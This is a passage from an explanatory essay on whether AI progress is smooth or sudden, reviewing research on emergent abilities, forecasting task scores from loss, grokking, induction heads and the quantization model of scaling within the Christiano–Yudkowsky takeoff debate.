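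Citations can also become more unequal without advances becoming larger. Lu and colleagues attribute the change to crowding, as more than half of the computer scientists who switched topics moved into AI and papers covered a narrower range of topics. If ten times as many newcomers all cite the transformer paper, inequality rises even though the transformer is no bigger an advance than before. Hanson acknowledged an opposite problem, that citations might depend on a paper's rank within its field. Every field has a best paper of the year, so every field would then show the same citation curve, however lumpy its progress was. Citation counts also leave out valuable methods that companies keep secret.

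The test is therefore weaker evidence than its place in MTAIR's model suggests, and its likelihood ratio should probably be close to 1. MTAIR also counts both lumpy research and smooth gains from scaling as signs that intelligence is easy to improve. Each inference is reasonable by itself, since a single insight and a bigger computer can both make progress easy. But because opposite patterns support the same conclusion, the model needs to distinguish the two mechanisms.

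### One curve, two conclusions

Christiano's side used smooth scaling as evidence that progress would be gradual. MTAIR used it as evidence that intelligence may be easy to improve, which makes very rapid progress more likely. The conclusions are compatible because progress without jumps can still be fast.

Under the Chinchilla formula, a hundredfold increase in effective compute roughly halves the reducible loss, whether that increase takes one year or ten.

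Like Christiano, Shulman thought that measured progress in AI software was continuous, but he also thought that broadly human-level AI would bring an intelligence explosion in less than a year. When Yudkowsky asked what would change his mind, Shulman named large kinks in the loss graphs for programming or for problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for undergraduates. They would have to come from a single discovery much bigger than the transformer rather than from larger inputs. Yudkowsky agreed that such kinks were more likely on his own view, but did not predict any within three years.

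The 2026 bend in OpenAI's loss record appears in roughly the kind of graph Shulman named, but it is evidence against his view only if a single discovery caused it.

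## From lower loss to success on tasks

Loss is an average over many tokens, and a task may depend on very few of them. Suppose that one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and that a model's average penalty on those tokens is 5 nats. If the model learned to get every sum right, its overall loss would fall by at most 0.00005 nats, too little to see on a graph. A smooth loss curve can therefore accompany a sudden gain in arithmetic, a steady gain or no gain at all, and researchers have to test models to find out which occurred.

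### GPT-3's scores plotted against loss

Lukas Finnveden made an early attempt to relate loss to task performance in his 2020 blog post *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*. While developing GPT-3, OpenAI had trained eight models of different sizes and published their scores on dozens of benchmarks. Finnveden plotted those scores against each model's loss instead of its size. All eight models were trained on 300 billion tokens, far more than a small model can use efficiently, so the small ones were unusually good for their size, and a trend fitted to size would have understated the benefit of scaling.

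Finnveden sorted the benchmarks into 11 categories and rescaled the scores so that guessing earned 0 and the best possible result earned 1. On a test with four options, where guessing gets 25%, a raw score of 40% becomes (40 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 0.2. Scores in most categories, from translation to reading comprehension, rose roughly linearly as the logarithm of the loss fell, and at similar rates. GPT-3 scored about as well as the trend from smaller models predicted, as one would expect from Christiano's argument.

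Three categories behaved differently. Scores for arithmetic and for unscrambling words stayed flat at first, then rose very fast near the end of the range. The third category was ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, and only the full-sized GPT-3 showed any sign of progress on it. ANLI's makers paid people to write questions that fooled a language model, retrained the model on those questions, and repeated the process. Finnveden suspected that arithmetic and unscrambling were narrow tasks that become easy once a model has learned the trick, and thought sudden gains were less likely across a wide range of tasks.

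OpenAI's graph of average performance curved sharply upwards at the end. Much of that curve came from the heavy weight on arithmetic, which had ten benchmarks while the average category had four or five. When Finnveden gave every category equal weight, the acceleration was much milder. Whether an average over benchmarks accelerates can therefore depend on how many of them test the same skill.

Finnveden then extended the trends with straight lines and S-shaped curves, while warning that noisy data make it hard to tell when an S-curve will bend. Near-perfect scores seemed to need at least a thousand times more compute, which would have cost about $1 billion in 2020. Finnveden thought it more likely than not that 100,000 to a million times more would be enough. That would have cost $100 billion to $1 trillion at 2020 prices, but perhaps $1 billion to $10 billion after five to ten years of improvements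 in hardware and software. Finnveden expected such a model to handle customer service and routine coding, but probably not most of the work in the economy.

The method assumes that two models with the same loss have the same abilities, even if one is small and trained on a lot of data and the other is large and trained on little. Researchers later tested this assumption, and it has held up better than the idea that every score rises smoothly as loss falls.

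### Abilities that smaller models lack

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collects dozens of cases like GPT-3's arithmetic. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. Scores stay near chance until models reach a certain scale, then rise well above chance.

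| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite false answers | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
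| Word in Context, a test of word meaning | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

The last row shows that a flat line is not necessarily a limit. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design, did better than chance after enough scaling.

Some techniques also help only above a threshold of scale. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, beat ordinary prompting only once training reached about 10^23 operations. One method of training models to follow instructions hurt the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer but improved that of models with around 100 billion. A laboratory that tried either method only on small models would have had good reason to abandon it. Wei and colleagues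 stressed that these thresholds can change, since better data can allow a smaller model to gain an ability.

These graphs look more abrupt than the underlying change because each step along the horizontal axis multiplies the compute. GPT-3 needed about 13 times as much compute to progress from three-digit sums to four- or five-digit ones. Ord's figures imply that effective compute grows twelvefold a year, so that increase would take about a year. AI Impacts' measure of discontinuity doesn't help much here, because any improvement on a flat trend counts as infinitely many years of progress.

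### How a harsh score can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps usually come from how researchers mark the answers. Their argument starts from the definition of loss. If a model's loss on a token is ℓ, the probability it gives to the right token is e^(−ℓ). When a task requires k tokens in a row and the marker accepts only a perfect answer, the chance of success is about

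e^(−ℓ) multiplied by itself k times, or e^(−kℓ).

The same formula covers janus's example of a task that any single mistake ruins. With 20 steps it gives:

| Accuracy per step | Loss per step | Average steps right | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 10 | 0.0001% |
| 0.70 | 0.357 | 14 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 16 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 18 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 19 | 36% |
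| 0.99 | 0.010 | 19.8 | 82% |

The average number of correct steps rises steadily from 10 to 19.8 out of 20. The chance of getting all 20 right stays close to zero over the first three rows, even though accuracy per step rises from 0.50 to 0.80. It then jumps from 12% to 82% over the last three rows. The loss per step falls throughout.

A small test makes the leap look even sharper. At an accuracy of 0.70 per step, the model succeeds about once in 1,250 attempts, so a test of 100 questions has a 92% chance of recording no successes. If it records none, the researcher plots a success rate of zero, although the true rate is about 0.08%.

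Schaeffer and colleagues tested both effects on the GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The jumps became smooth slopes when they rescored the same answers by token edit distance, which counts how many tokens are wrong. They then went back to scoring by accuracy but added many more questions, and found that even the smallest models did better than chance. Accuracy also fell with the length of the answer, roughly as the formula predicts. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that errors on different tokens are not independent, as the formula assumes, but it matched the data well enough to explain the shape of the curve.

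Over 92% of the reported emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a set of more than 200 tasks, appeared under two scores: exact match, which requires a perfect answer, and multiple-choice grade, which gives credit only if the model assigns the right option the highest probability. This percentage would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench tasks that use those two scores, because more examples of any pattern will appear under a widely used score. A stronger test used Google's LaMDA models, whose outputs were public. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped, its Brier score, which depends on the probability the model gives to every option, improved gradually.

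The researchers also made abilities seem to appear suddenly in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported emergence, by choosing a strict enough metric.

Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this explanation. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell with scale even among small models whose scores were flat, but they could not use this to predict the scale at which scores would jump. They thought harsh scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, since jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

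### Thresholds that remain under gentler scores

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, provided the most direct evidence that some thresholds are real. They trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, all with the same architecture, tokeniser and mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested the models on 12 sets of questions and, like Finnveden, plotted the scores against loss.

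Eight of the 12 scores improved from the start. The other four stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. These were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They had about the same threshold even though their subjects, languages and answer formats differed. Difficulty may explain the threshold, because a multiple-choice reading test with a similar format had none.

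Du and colleagues then replaced accuracy on the two exams with continuous scores. The probability that models gave to the right option also stayed flat until a loss of about 2.2. The Brier score improved earlier, but Du and colleagues explain why that need not be progress. The score adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities for the four options and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. A model that knows nothing about the subject and puts 70% on an option chosen at random and 10% on each of the others has an average Brier score of 1.02. If it learns to put 25% on every option, its score improves to 0.75, although it still knows nothing about the subject. The models did not get below 0.75 until their loss reached about 2.2. A gradually improving Brier score is therefore weaker evidence against emergence, at least until it beats the score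 for an even guess.

The threshold Du and colleagues found is a bend and not a jump. Scores rose gradually once the loss was below 2.2. Schaeffer and colleagues had identified two parts to the original claim, that abilities appear sharply and that they appear unpredictably. Du and colleagues' data support the second much better than the first. (They also suggest a link with grokking, in which a network masters a task long after it has memorised the training examples.)

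Some tasks may have thresholds because a small network cannot do the necessary computation. Wei and colleagues suggested that a problem with a certain number of sequential steps might need a network with at least that many layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives an artificial example, a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve without a minimum number of layers, and presents it as a counterexample to the idea that emergence is a mirage. However, large models have many layers and can write out intermediate steps, which gives them another pass through those layers for every token, so it is uncertain how often such a limit matters for them.

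Success on a task also depends partly on chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained many copies of the same network to add numbers, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. They then tested the copies on longer sums than any in training. At many model sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some copies doing well and others badly. Depending on which seed the researchers chose, performance across model sizes could show a smooth curve or a sudden jump. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in small language models. All ten copies with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned to continue a repeated sequence, but some of the smaller copies never did.

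If every copy scored either 5% or 95%, and scaling up raised the share of successful copies from 10% to 90%, the average score would rise smoothly from 14% to 86%, even though no model scored near the middle. A company that could afford to train its largest model only once would get one result or the other. The experiments used small networks and simple tasks, so they do not establish how much luck still affects the results of models thousands of times larger.

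### Which score matters

Even if giving partial credit removes a jump in scores, people may have good reason to care about whether the whole answer is right. A program with one wrong line may not run, and a payment with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong account. Partial credit can also reward the wrong thing. If the answer to a sum is 5,000, scoring by digit gives 9,000 more credit than 4,999, which is much closer.

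*U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) criticises token edit distance on similar grounds. On a word-unscrambling task, the metric barely distinguished easy questions from hard ones once models passed a certain amount of compute, and it was only weakly related to whether models found the right word. Even if such a metric improves smoothly, it is of little use for forecasting success on the task.

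Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is most useful as advice to developers, who can track accuracy on each step and see an ability improving while the overall success rate is still zero. People who use only the finished product will still experience the change as sudden. Christiano's claim of gradual progress and Yudkowsky's expectation of surprise can both fit the 20-step table, depending on which column someone looks at.

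### From one loss to many scores

Task scores may not change smoothly with compute, so many researchers try to predict them from loss. Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes, trained on different numbers of tokens, fell on the same curve of score against loss, which supports Finnveden's assumption that loss is the right variable. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports the same result for several ways of stretching a limited supply of data. *Small-Scale Experiments* calls this the perplexity-capability correspondence and cites evidence that it holds across architectures and even tokenisers, provided the training data stay the same.

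The correspondence between loss and task performance does not resolve Gwern's objection that nobody could have predicted GPT-3's abilities from the trend line. Someone who has seen only models with losses above 2.2 can't predict the MMLU score of a model with a loss of 2.1. OpenAI published a list of the log-perplexities at which it saw new abilities, but it too could identify each threshold only after a model had crossed it.

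The correspondence between loss and success on tasks weakens when the data change. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compared models trained on two collections of web data, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, the two sets of models followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured loss on computer code, the C4 models seemed much better for a given loss. On CoQA, a set of questions in conversation form, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which training data looked better. No text is neutral for measuring loss, so a claim that one model should be more capable because it has lower loss depends partly on which text was chosen to measure it.

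Lourie and colleagues also re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported that performance scales reliably. Only 18 of them (39%) had scores that followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores fell as loss improved, changed direction, jumped, varied too much to interpret or showed no trend. For ten of the tasks, they could compare the results with those of another project. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, had a clean trend in one project and an irregular one in the other, even though the set-ups differed in ordinary ways, such as the number of answer options.

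The 39% figure probably doesn't generalize. It comes from one collection of fairly small models, and a task can look trendless because the models differ too little. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no visible trend in one project but a clearer one in the other, where the models covered a wider range of losses. Lourie and colleagues call the laws unreliable under current practice and expect that better methods might help. Still, their result means that a forecaster can't assume a smooth curve on a task nobody has checked.

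Loss is an imperfect guide to success on tasks partly because it is an average, which discards information. Suppose one model gives every correct token a probability of 0.5, and another gives half of them 0.9 and the other half 0.278. Both have a loss of 0.693, but the second model will do far better on a task that depends mainly on the tokens it gives 0.9.

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu and colleagues tried to recover some of that information by training a small neural network to forecast task scores. They trained it on data from 144 runs of language models with between 90 million and 1 billion parameters, each tested repeatedly on 66 tasks. For a new run, the network receives the scores from the first 20% of training and the model's probabilities on 256,000 individual tokens, and predicts the scores for the remaining 80%. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with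 3.56 for a standard S-shaped formula that converts loss into accuracy. The formula had an advantage in this comparison, because Hu and colleagues gave it the true future loss instead of requiring it to predict the loss as well.

The forecaster was also better than the standard formula at predicting which of two runs would finish ahead, with 76.6% accuracy compared with 63.7%. It worked even on 13 tasks that Hu and colleagues had left out of its training.

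A version of the forecaster that used only a model's past scores on a task achieved about 90% of the reduction in error, and the individual token probabilities supplied the rest. Adding the average loss to past scores did not help, so the model's early scores were more useful for forecasting than its loss. But a developer has to complete a fifth of the training run to collect the scores the method needs. The tasks were also all classification problems, which leaves out long pieces of work such as writing a program.

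### Forecasts before training

Fitting a curve to results from models that have already been trained shows that loss and success on a task are related. Forecasting requires more, because the forecaster has to choose the task, the formula and the data before seeing the result. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether task success is predictable comes from conflating the two.

Direct forecasts from compute work best once an ability is visible. Krajewski and colleagues fitted a formula to benchmark scores from runs of up to 6 × 10^21 operations and predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger, with an average error below 3 percentage points. But they fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above guessing, because lower scores were too noisy. This restriction is sensible for planning, but it leaves out the part of the curve where an emergent ability would appear.

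A measure tied more closely to the task can extend the range of forecasts. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) replaced general loss with measures based on expert solutions to the task. It used the first 80,000 steps of training to predict scores at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training. These predictions were typically off by 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.5 to 5.9 for forecasts from general loss or compute.

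*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) comes closer to planning an ability in advance. The researchers set out to match a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a combined benchmark score, and used small runs to estimate the model size this would take. They then trained a model with eight times the compute of their largest earlier run, and both its loss and its score lay on the predicted curves. A combined score is easier to predict than a single ability because sudden gains on different tasks partly average out.

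Marin's Delphi project illustrates how much harder benchmark scores are to forecast than loss. Marin published its loss forecast before training, and the finished model came within 0.2% of it. For benchmarks such as GSM8K, the project needed a second formula to convert loss into accuracy. Marin's own smaller models still scored at chance, so it had to fit that formula to other organisations' models. A company building the world's most capable model cannot use this method for an ability that no existing model has.

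van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to get information from models that score almost zero. They make each question easier by revealing part of a worked solution, and measure how accuracy changes with the size of the hint. A small model that can't solve any problem alone may solve some after seeing half of the solution. Larger hints and larger models turn out to have similar effects, so one formula can cover both:

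accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = a × log₁₀(compute) + b × hint + c

The full version adds a lower and an upper limit on accuracy. With the invented values a = 1.5, b = 6 and c = −35.55, a model trained with 10^20 operations would solve 0.4% of the problems without help, which is hard to distinguish from zero. It would solve 7% if given half the solution as a hint and 26% if given three quarters. These last two results are easy to measure, and together with results from other small models they determine a, b and c. The formula then forecasts that a model trained with 10^23 operations, a thousand times as many, would solve 26% without a hint.

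On the Delphi models, a version of this method used runs of at most 10^20 operations to forecast the GSM8K score of the 10^23 run. In that version, a stronger model that had the solution influenced the smaller model's choice of each token. The forecast was within 3 points of the true score, 25.9%. An ordinary S-curve fitted to the same runs gave a forecast 13 points too low. Adding runs of up to 10^22 operations reduced the S-curve's error only to 12 points, because those models still scored close to zero without hints.

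Across five model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median forecasting error from 21 points to 4.3. The ordinary method's worst forecast was for the largest model in one family. The family's two smallest models constrained the curve so little that it predicted a score of nearly 100%, but the largest model scored 12%. With hints, a forecast from the same two models was off by 3 points.

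These were still forecasts of models that already existed. Van Adrichem and colleagues held back the larger models' scores when they fitted each curve, but they had chosen the formula's shape after studying whole model families, including the largest members. Only Delphi was a proper ladder trained on one recipe. Chance differences between training runs also affected the forecasts. On Delphi, averaging several copies at most of the smaller sizes gave a mean error of 3.3 points, compared with 10.2 when using one copy at each size. A forecast published before a training run, on a task where every smaller model fails, would be a stronger test.

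Success is harder to forecast on long tasks, because the formula for all-or-nothing success magnifies small errors in the predicted loss. Suppose a forecaster expects a loss of 0.05 per step, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.07. For a task of 20 steps, the chance of success is then between 25% and 55%, which is a useful range. For 200 steps, it is between about one in a million and one in 400. A forecast of loss that is accurate enough to plan a training run can therefore be nearly useless for predicting whether the model will complete a month-long project. If models can notice and correct their own mistakes, the formula will be too pessimistic, but the forecaster then has to predict that ability as well.

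These methods also work only on tasks for which somebody has written a test. Wei and colleagues pointed out that GPT-3's developers had not explicitly trained it on the tasks it turned out to perform, and that probably nobody knew the full range of what such models could do. Hints require even more preparation, since each problem needs a verified solution whose reasoning a model can follow. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect such problems to become harder to find as models improve. Forecasters would then have the least information about original research and other new work, which is where forecasts of HLMI most need it.

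## Sudden learning within a single training run

A second version of the analogy compares the training of a single model to the progress of the whole field. Networks sometimes make almost no progress on a task for most of a training run and then master it quickly. If AI as a whole develops the same way, years of slow progress would be a poor guide to how close HLMI is.

### Grokking

The best-known case is grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has memorised its training examples. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer of about 400,000 parameters on division modulo 97. Numbers in this arithmetic wrap around as on a 97-hour clock, where ten hours after 90 o'clock is 3 o'clock. Dividing x by y means finding the number that gives x when multiplied by y. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no hint that 5 comes after 4.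 Power and colleagues trained it on half of the division table and tested it on the other half.

The network solved the training equations almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps. On the held-out half of the table, it did little better than chance until about step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to become nearly perfect. Its loss on the held-out half rose for most of the first 100,000 steps. With the researchers' usual batch of 512 equations, the network would go through each training equation about 110,000 times in a million steps.

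The published graph has a logarithmic time axis, which makes the rise in held-out accuracy look quicker than it was. The rise happened somewhere between step 100,000 and step 1,000,000, an interval that would fill nine tenths of a linear axis.

The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. On a related task, combining permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues varied the share of the table they used for training. Between 25% and 30%, each percentage point removed increased the median time before the network generalised by 40% to 50%. Going from 30% to 25% would therefore make training take five to eight times as long. With larger training sets, the delay shrank, and training and test accuracy rose closer together.

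On some tasks, the network never learned to generalise in the time allowed. For one of the more complicated formulas, it only memorised its examples, even when trained on 95% of the table. An observer could not have used the flat test scores alone to distinguish this network from one that was about to succeed.

Language models train under very different conditions, processing most of their text only once or a few times, which leaves less room for them to memorise examples long before they generalise. But Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking outside arithmetic, on images, language and molecules, and also found ways to eliminate it from arithmetic. They explain it by the overall size of a network's parameters. Plotted against that size, training loss is typically shaped like an L and test loss like a U. Large parameters let a network fit its training examples easily,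 but it generalises well only when their size is in a middle range, at the bottom of the U. A network that starts with parameters that are too large fits the examples quickly, then drifts slowly towards that range. On this account, the delay in generalising results partly from how researchers set up the run.

### Gradual change beneath the jump

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network was doing during the delay between memorising and generalising. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised those pairs quickly and generalised after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training set. They then reverse-engineered the trained network to find out how it added.

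The network had learned to turn numbers into angles. In the simplest version of the method, each number n becomes n/113 of a full turn, so 100 becomes 318.6 degrees and 50 becomes 159.3 degrees. They add up to 477.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 117.9 degrees. That is the angle for 37, which equals 100 + 50 modulo 113. The network scores each possible answer by the cosine of the gap between its angle and the total, so the right answer, which has no gap, scores 1.

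With this version alone, 38 would score 0.998, almost as much as 37. The trained network avoided this near-tie by adding up the scores from five frequencies, in which a step from one number to the next is 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 or 52/113 of a full turn. If all five had equal weight, 37 would score 5 and 38 would score −1.97. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies, the network became much worse, but when they removed everything else, it became slightly better.

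Knowing the method made two new measures of progress possible. Restricted loss is the network's loss when its output contains only the five frequencies, so it falls as the new method improves. Excluded loss is the network's loss on the training examples when those frequencies are removed from its output, so it rises as the network relies less on memorised answers.

| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
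|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The network spent about 8,000 epochs building its method of addition while the test loss stayed flat. The loss then dropped suddenly as weight decay removed the memorised answers. Weight decay is a standard technique that shrinks every parameter at each step, here by 0.1%, which alone would halve a parameter in about 690 steps. The angle method needs smaller parameters than a memorised table does, so weight decay pushes the network towards it.

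*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) uses this difference in parameter size to explain why the transition takes so long. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) theorises that the frequencies a network learns are determined by a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which features with favourable random starting values come to dominate. The role of weight decay is less certain than the sequence of phases suggests. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or another technique to restrain the parameters, yet Power and colleagues' million-step run used no weight decay.

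These results show that a flat curve need not mean a lack of progress, but they are much less useful for warning of a sudden jump. Nanda and colleagues could calculate restricted loss only because they already knew which frequencies the finished network used. They say they have no general way to predict when a jump will happen, and that their measures apply only to small networks on this one task. Even in hindsight, the analysis took a lot of manual work.

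The idea of looking for hidden progress came from *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022). The paper studied sparse parity, a task in which a network receives a string of random bits and has to determine whether a small hidden subset contains an odd number of ones. If 3 bits out of 50 matter, there are 19,600 possible trios. Knowing two of the three doesn't help, because the third is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Accuracy therefore stays at 50% until the network has identified all three.

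Several kinds of network learned such problems abruptly after a long plateau. The plateau lengthened steeply as the number of relevant bits grew, much as it would if training were a blind search through the combinations. But Barak and colleagues showed mathematically that each step slightly strengthened the network's response to the right bits, so training was not a blind search. This steady progress did not show up in either loss or accuracy.

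### Induction heads in language models

Language models go through at least one abrupt change during training that is large enough to see in the loss. It involves attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that continues patterns from earlier in the text. If "Dursley" followed "Mrs" on the first page of a novel, an induction head raises the probability of "Dursley" the next time "Mrs" appears.

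This takes two heads in different layers. A head in the earlier layer labels each token with a copy of the token before it, so "Dursley" gets the label "Mrs". When "Mrs" comes up again, the induction head in the later layer finds the token with that label and raises the probability of "Dursley" as the next word.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. It measured how much a model benefits from context by subtracting the model's loss on the 500th token of a passage from its loss on the 50th. Early in training the difference was less than 0.15 nats. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens it rose to roughly 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training. Induction heads formed in the same interval, which was perhaps the first 1% or 2% of a large model's training.

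The overall loss fell more steeply during the change, leaving a visible bump in a curve that was otherwise steadily flattening. The bump was visible because repeated names and phrases occur in almost every text, whereas learning arithmetic would change the overall loss far too little to see. Some predictions became worse. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "The Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

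Olsson and colleagues tested whether induction heads caused the sudden improvement. One-layer transformers, which normally cannot form induction heads, never showed it. When the researchers changed the architecture so that one layer was enough, one-layer models improved suddenly too, and deeper models did so earlier than before. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their ability to learn from context.

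The evidence for large models is weaker because the researchers did not remove heads from their full-scale models and had only about 15 saved versions of each to show when the changes took place. The models may instead have learned at that point to combine their layers in general, which would have produced induction heads along with other useful mechanisms.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) shows the sequence more clearly in a smaller experiment. Each prompt contained two of five possible labels, and a transformer had to choose the correct one. It first learned to guess between the two labels in the prompt, which gives a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Then the loss fell abruptly to almost zero as induction heads formed, and accuracy reached 99.99%. Heads in the first layer had contributed directly to the early predictions, but by the end of training, cutting their direct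 link to the output reduced accuracy only to 99.98%, so the induction mechanism had largely replaced the earlier one.

Chance can also matter, since some of Baherwani and colleagues' smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, which is what an induction head typically does.

In *Where to Find Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking in saved versions of a larger model, OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters and sends each token through a few of its many specialised sub-networks. For some groups of training examples, the loss levelled off before the model began to improve on related test questions. In the meantime, the routes that different examples took through the sub-networks became more alike, which suggests that the model was replacing separate memorised answers with shared methods. Different groups went through this change at different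 times, so the overall loss need not have jumped.

### Many small jumps, one smooth curve

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers a theory of how abrupt learning could produce a smooth scaling law. In this theory, knowledge and skills come in separate chunks, called quanta, and a network learns the most frequently used ones first.

Rank the skills from the most used to the least used. Suppose that the share of tokens that depend on skill number k is

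p(k) = c × k^−(a+1)

where a sets how quickly use declines and c makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose also that lacking the relevant skill adds one nat to the loss on a token. After a network has learned the first n skills, its remaining loss equals the share of tokens that depend on all the others:

L − E = p(n+1) + p(n+2) + … ≈ (c/a) × n^−a

Approximating the sum with an integral gives a power law in the number of skills. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, loss also follows a power law in model size, with the same exponent.

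If a = 0.5, c is about 0.383. With 1,000 skills, the network still lacks the skill needed for about 2.4% of tokens, so its remaining loss is 0.024 nats. With 10,000 skills, the remaining loss is 0.0077 nats. Learning ten times as many skills cuts the remaining loss by a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.2.

No single jump is visible on this part of the curve because learning the 1,000th skill reduces the remaining loss by only about 0.05%, whereas learning the first reduces it by 38%. The theory therefore implies that jumps are visible early in training and later become too small to see in the average loss, which fits the timing of the induction-head bump.

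In one artificial test, Michaud and colleagues trained a network on many sparse-parity problems, some much more common than others. The network learned each problem abruptly, but the total loss fell smoothly. They also automatically sorted a language model's predictions into skills, and tentatively found that the skills' frequencies roughly followed the required power law.

The Chinchilla formula allows a further check. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, the number of skills it can learn from D tokens grows as D^(1/(a+1)), and the remaining loss falls as D^(−a/(a+1)), where a is the size exponent. Hoffmann and colleagues published a size exponent of 0.34, which implies a data exponent of 0.25, close to the 0.28 they reported. The match is worse in the corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues. Its size exponent of 0.35 implies a data exponent of 0.26, but they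 found 0.37.

The assumption that frequency determines the order of learning is also too simple. A sparse-parity problem with more relevant bits takes longer to learn even if it is equally common, and an induction head cannot work until the head that supplies its labels has formed. The theory shows that abrupt learning and a smooth loss curve are compatible, and it is a plausible but unproven account of language models.

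If it is roughly right, an important ability could arrive abruptly without a noticeable change in the loss curve, because how often a skill helps predict text has little to do with how much it matters. But research probably draws on thousands of skills. If a model with most of them can already do some useful research, its ability will improve gradually as it learns the rest. A jump is more likely if the model lacks one skill without which the others are useless.

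### From one model to the whole field

Christiano accepts that abrupt shifts occur during training. In *Takeoff speeds*, he argues that evolution can go from not selecting for a trait to selecting for it strongly, but that nothing similar will happen to AI projects. He adds that something similar often does happen under stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that adjusts a network's parameters, but that "it doesn't happen at the level of the ML community as a whole" (quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*).

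He reasons that developers want useful systems all along. Gradient descent strengthens a skill only once that skill begins to reduce the loss, which may depend on what the network has already learned. But a company can care from the start whether its product can write working code.

Comparing models only after they are trained also hides many jumps. Induction heads formed within the first 5 billion tokens of training, and OpenAI trained every size of GPT-3 on 300 billion, so each GPT-3 model should have been long past the change by the time anyone used it. Olsson and colleagues found that models of many sizes benefited about equally from context, so a graph of that benefit across finished models would be almost flat, even though the benefit rose steeply during each training run.

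Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who wrote *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, doubts that progress in the field will stay so smooth. He gave only a 30% chance that people will continually pursue every simple and powerful improvement to their AI systems. Researchers have missed such improvements before. For example, many turned away from neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book about the limits of simple networks.

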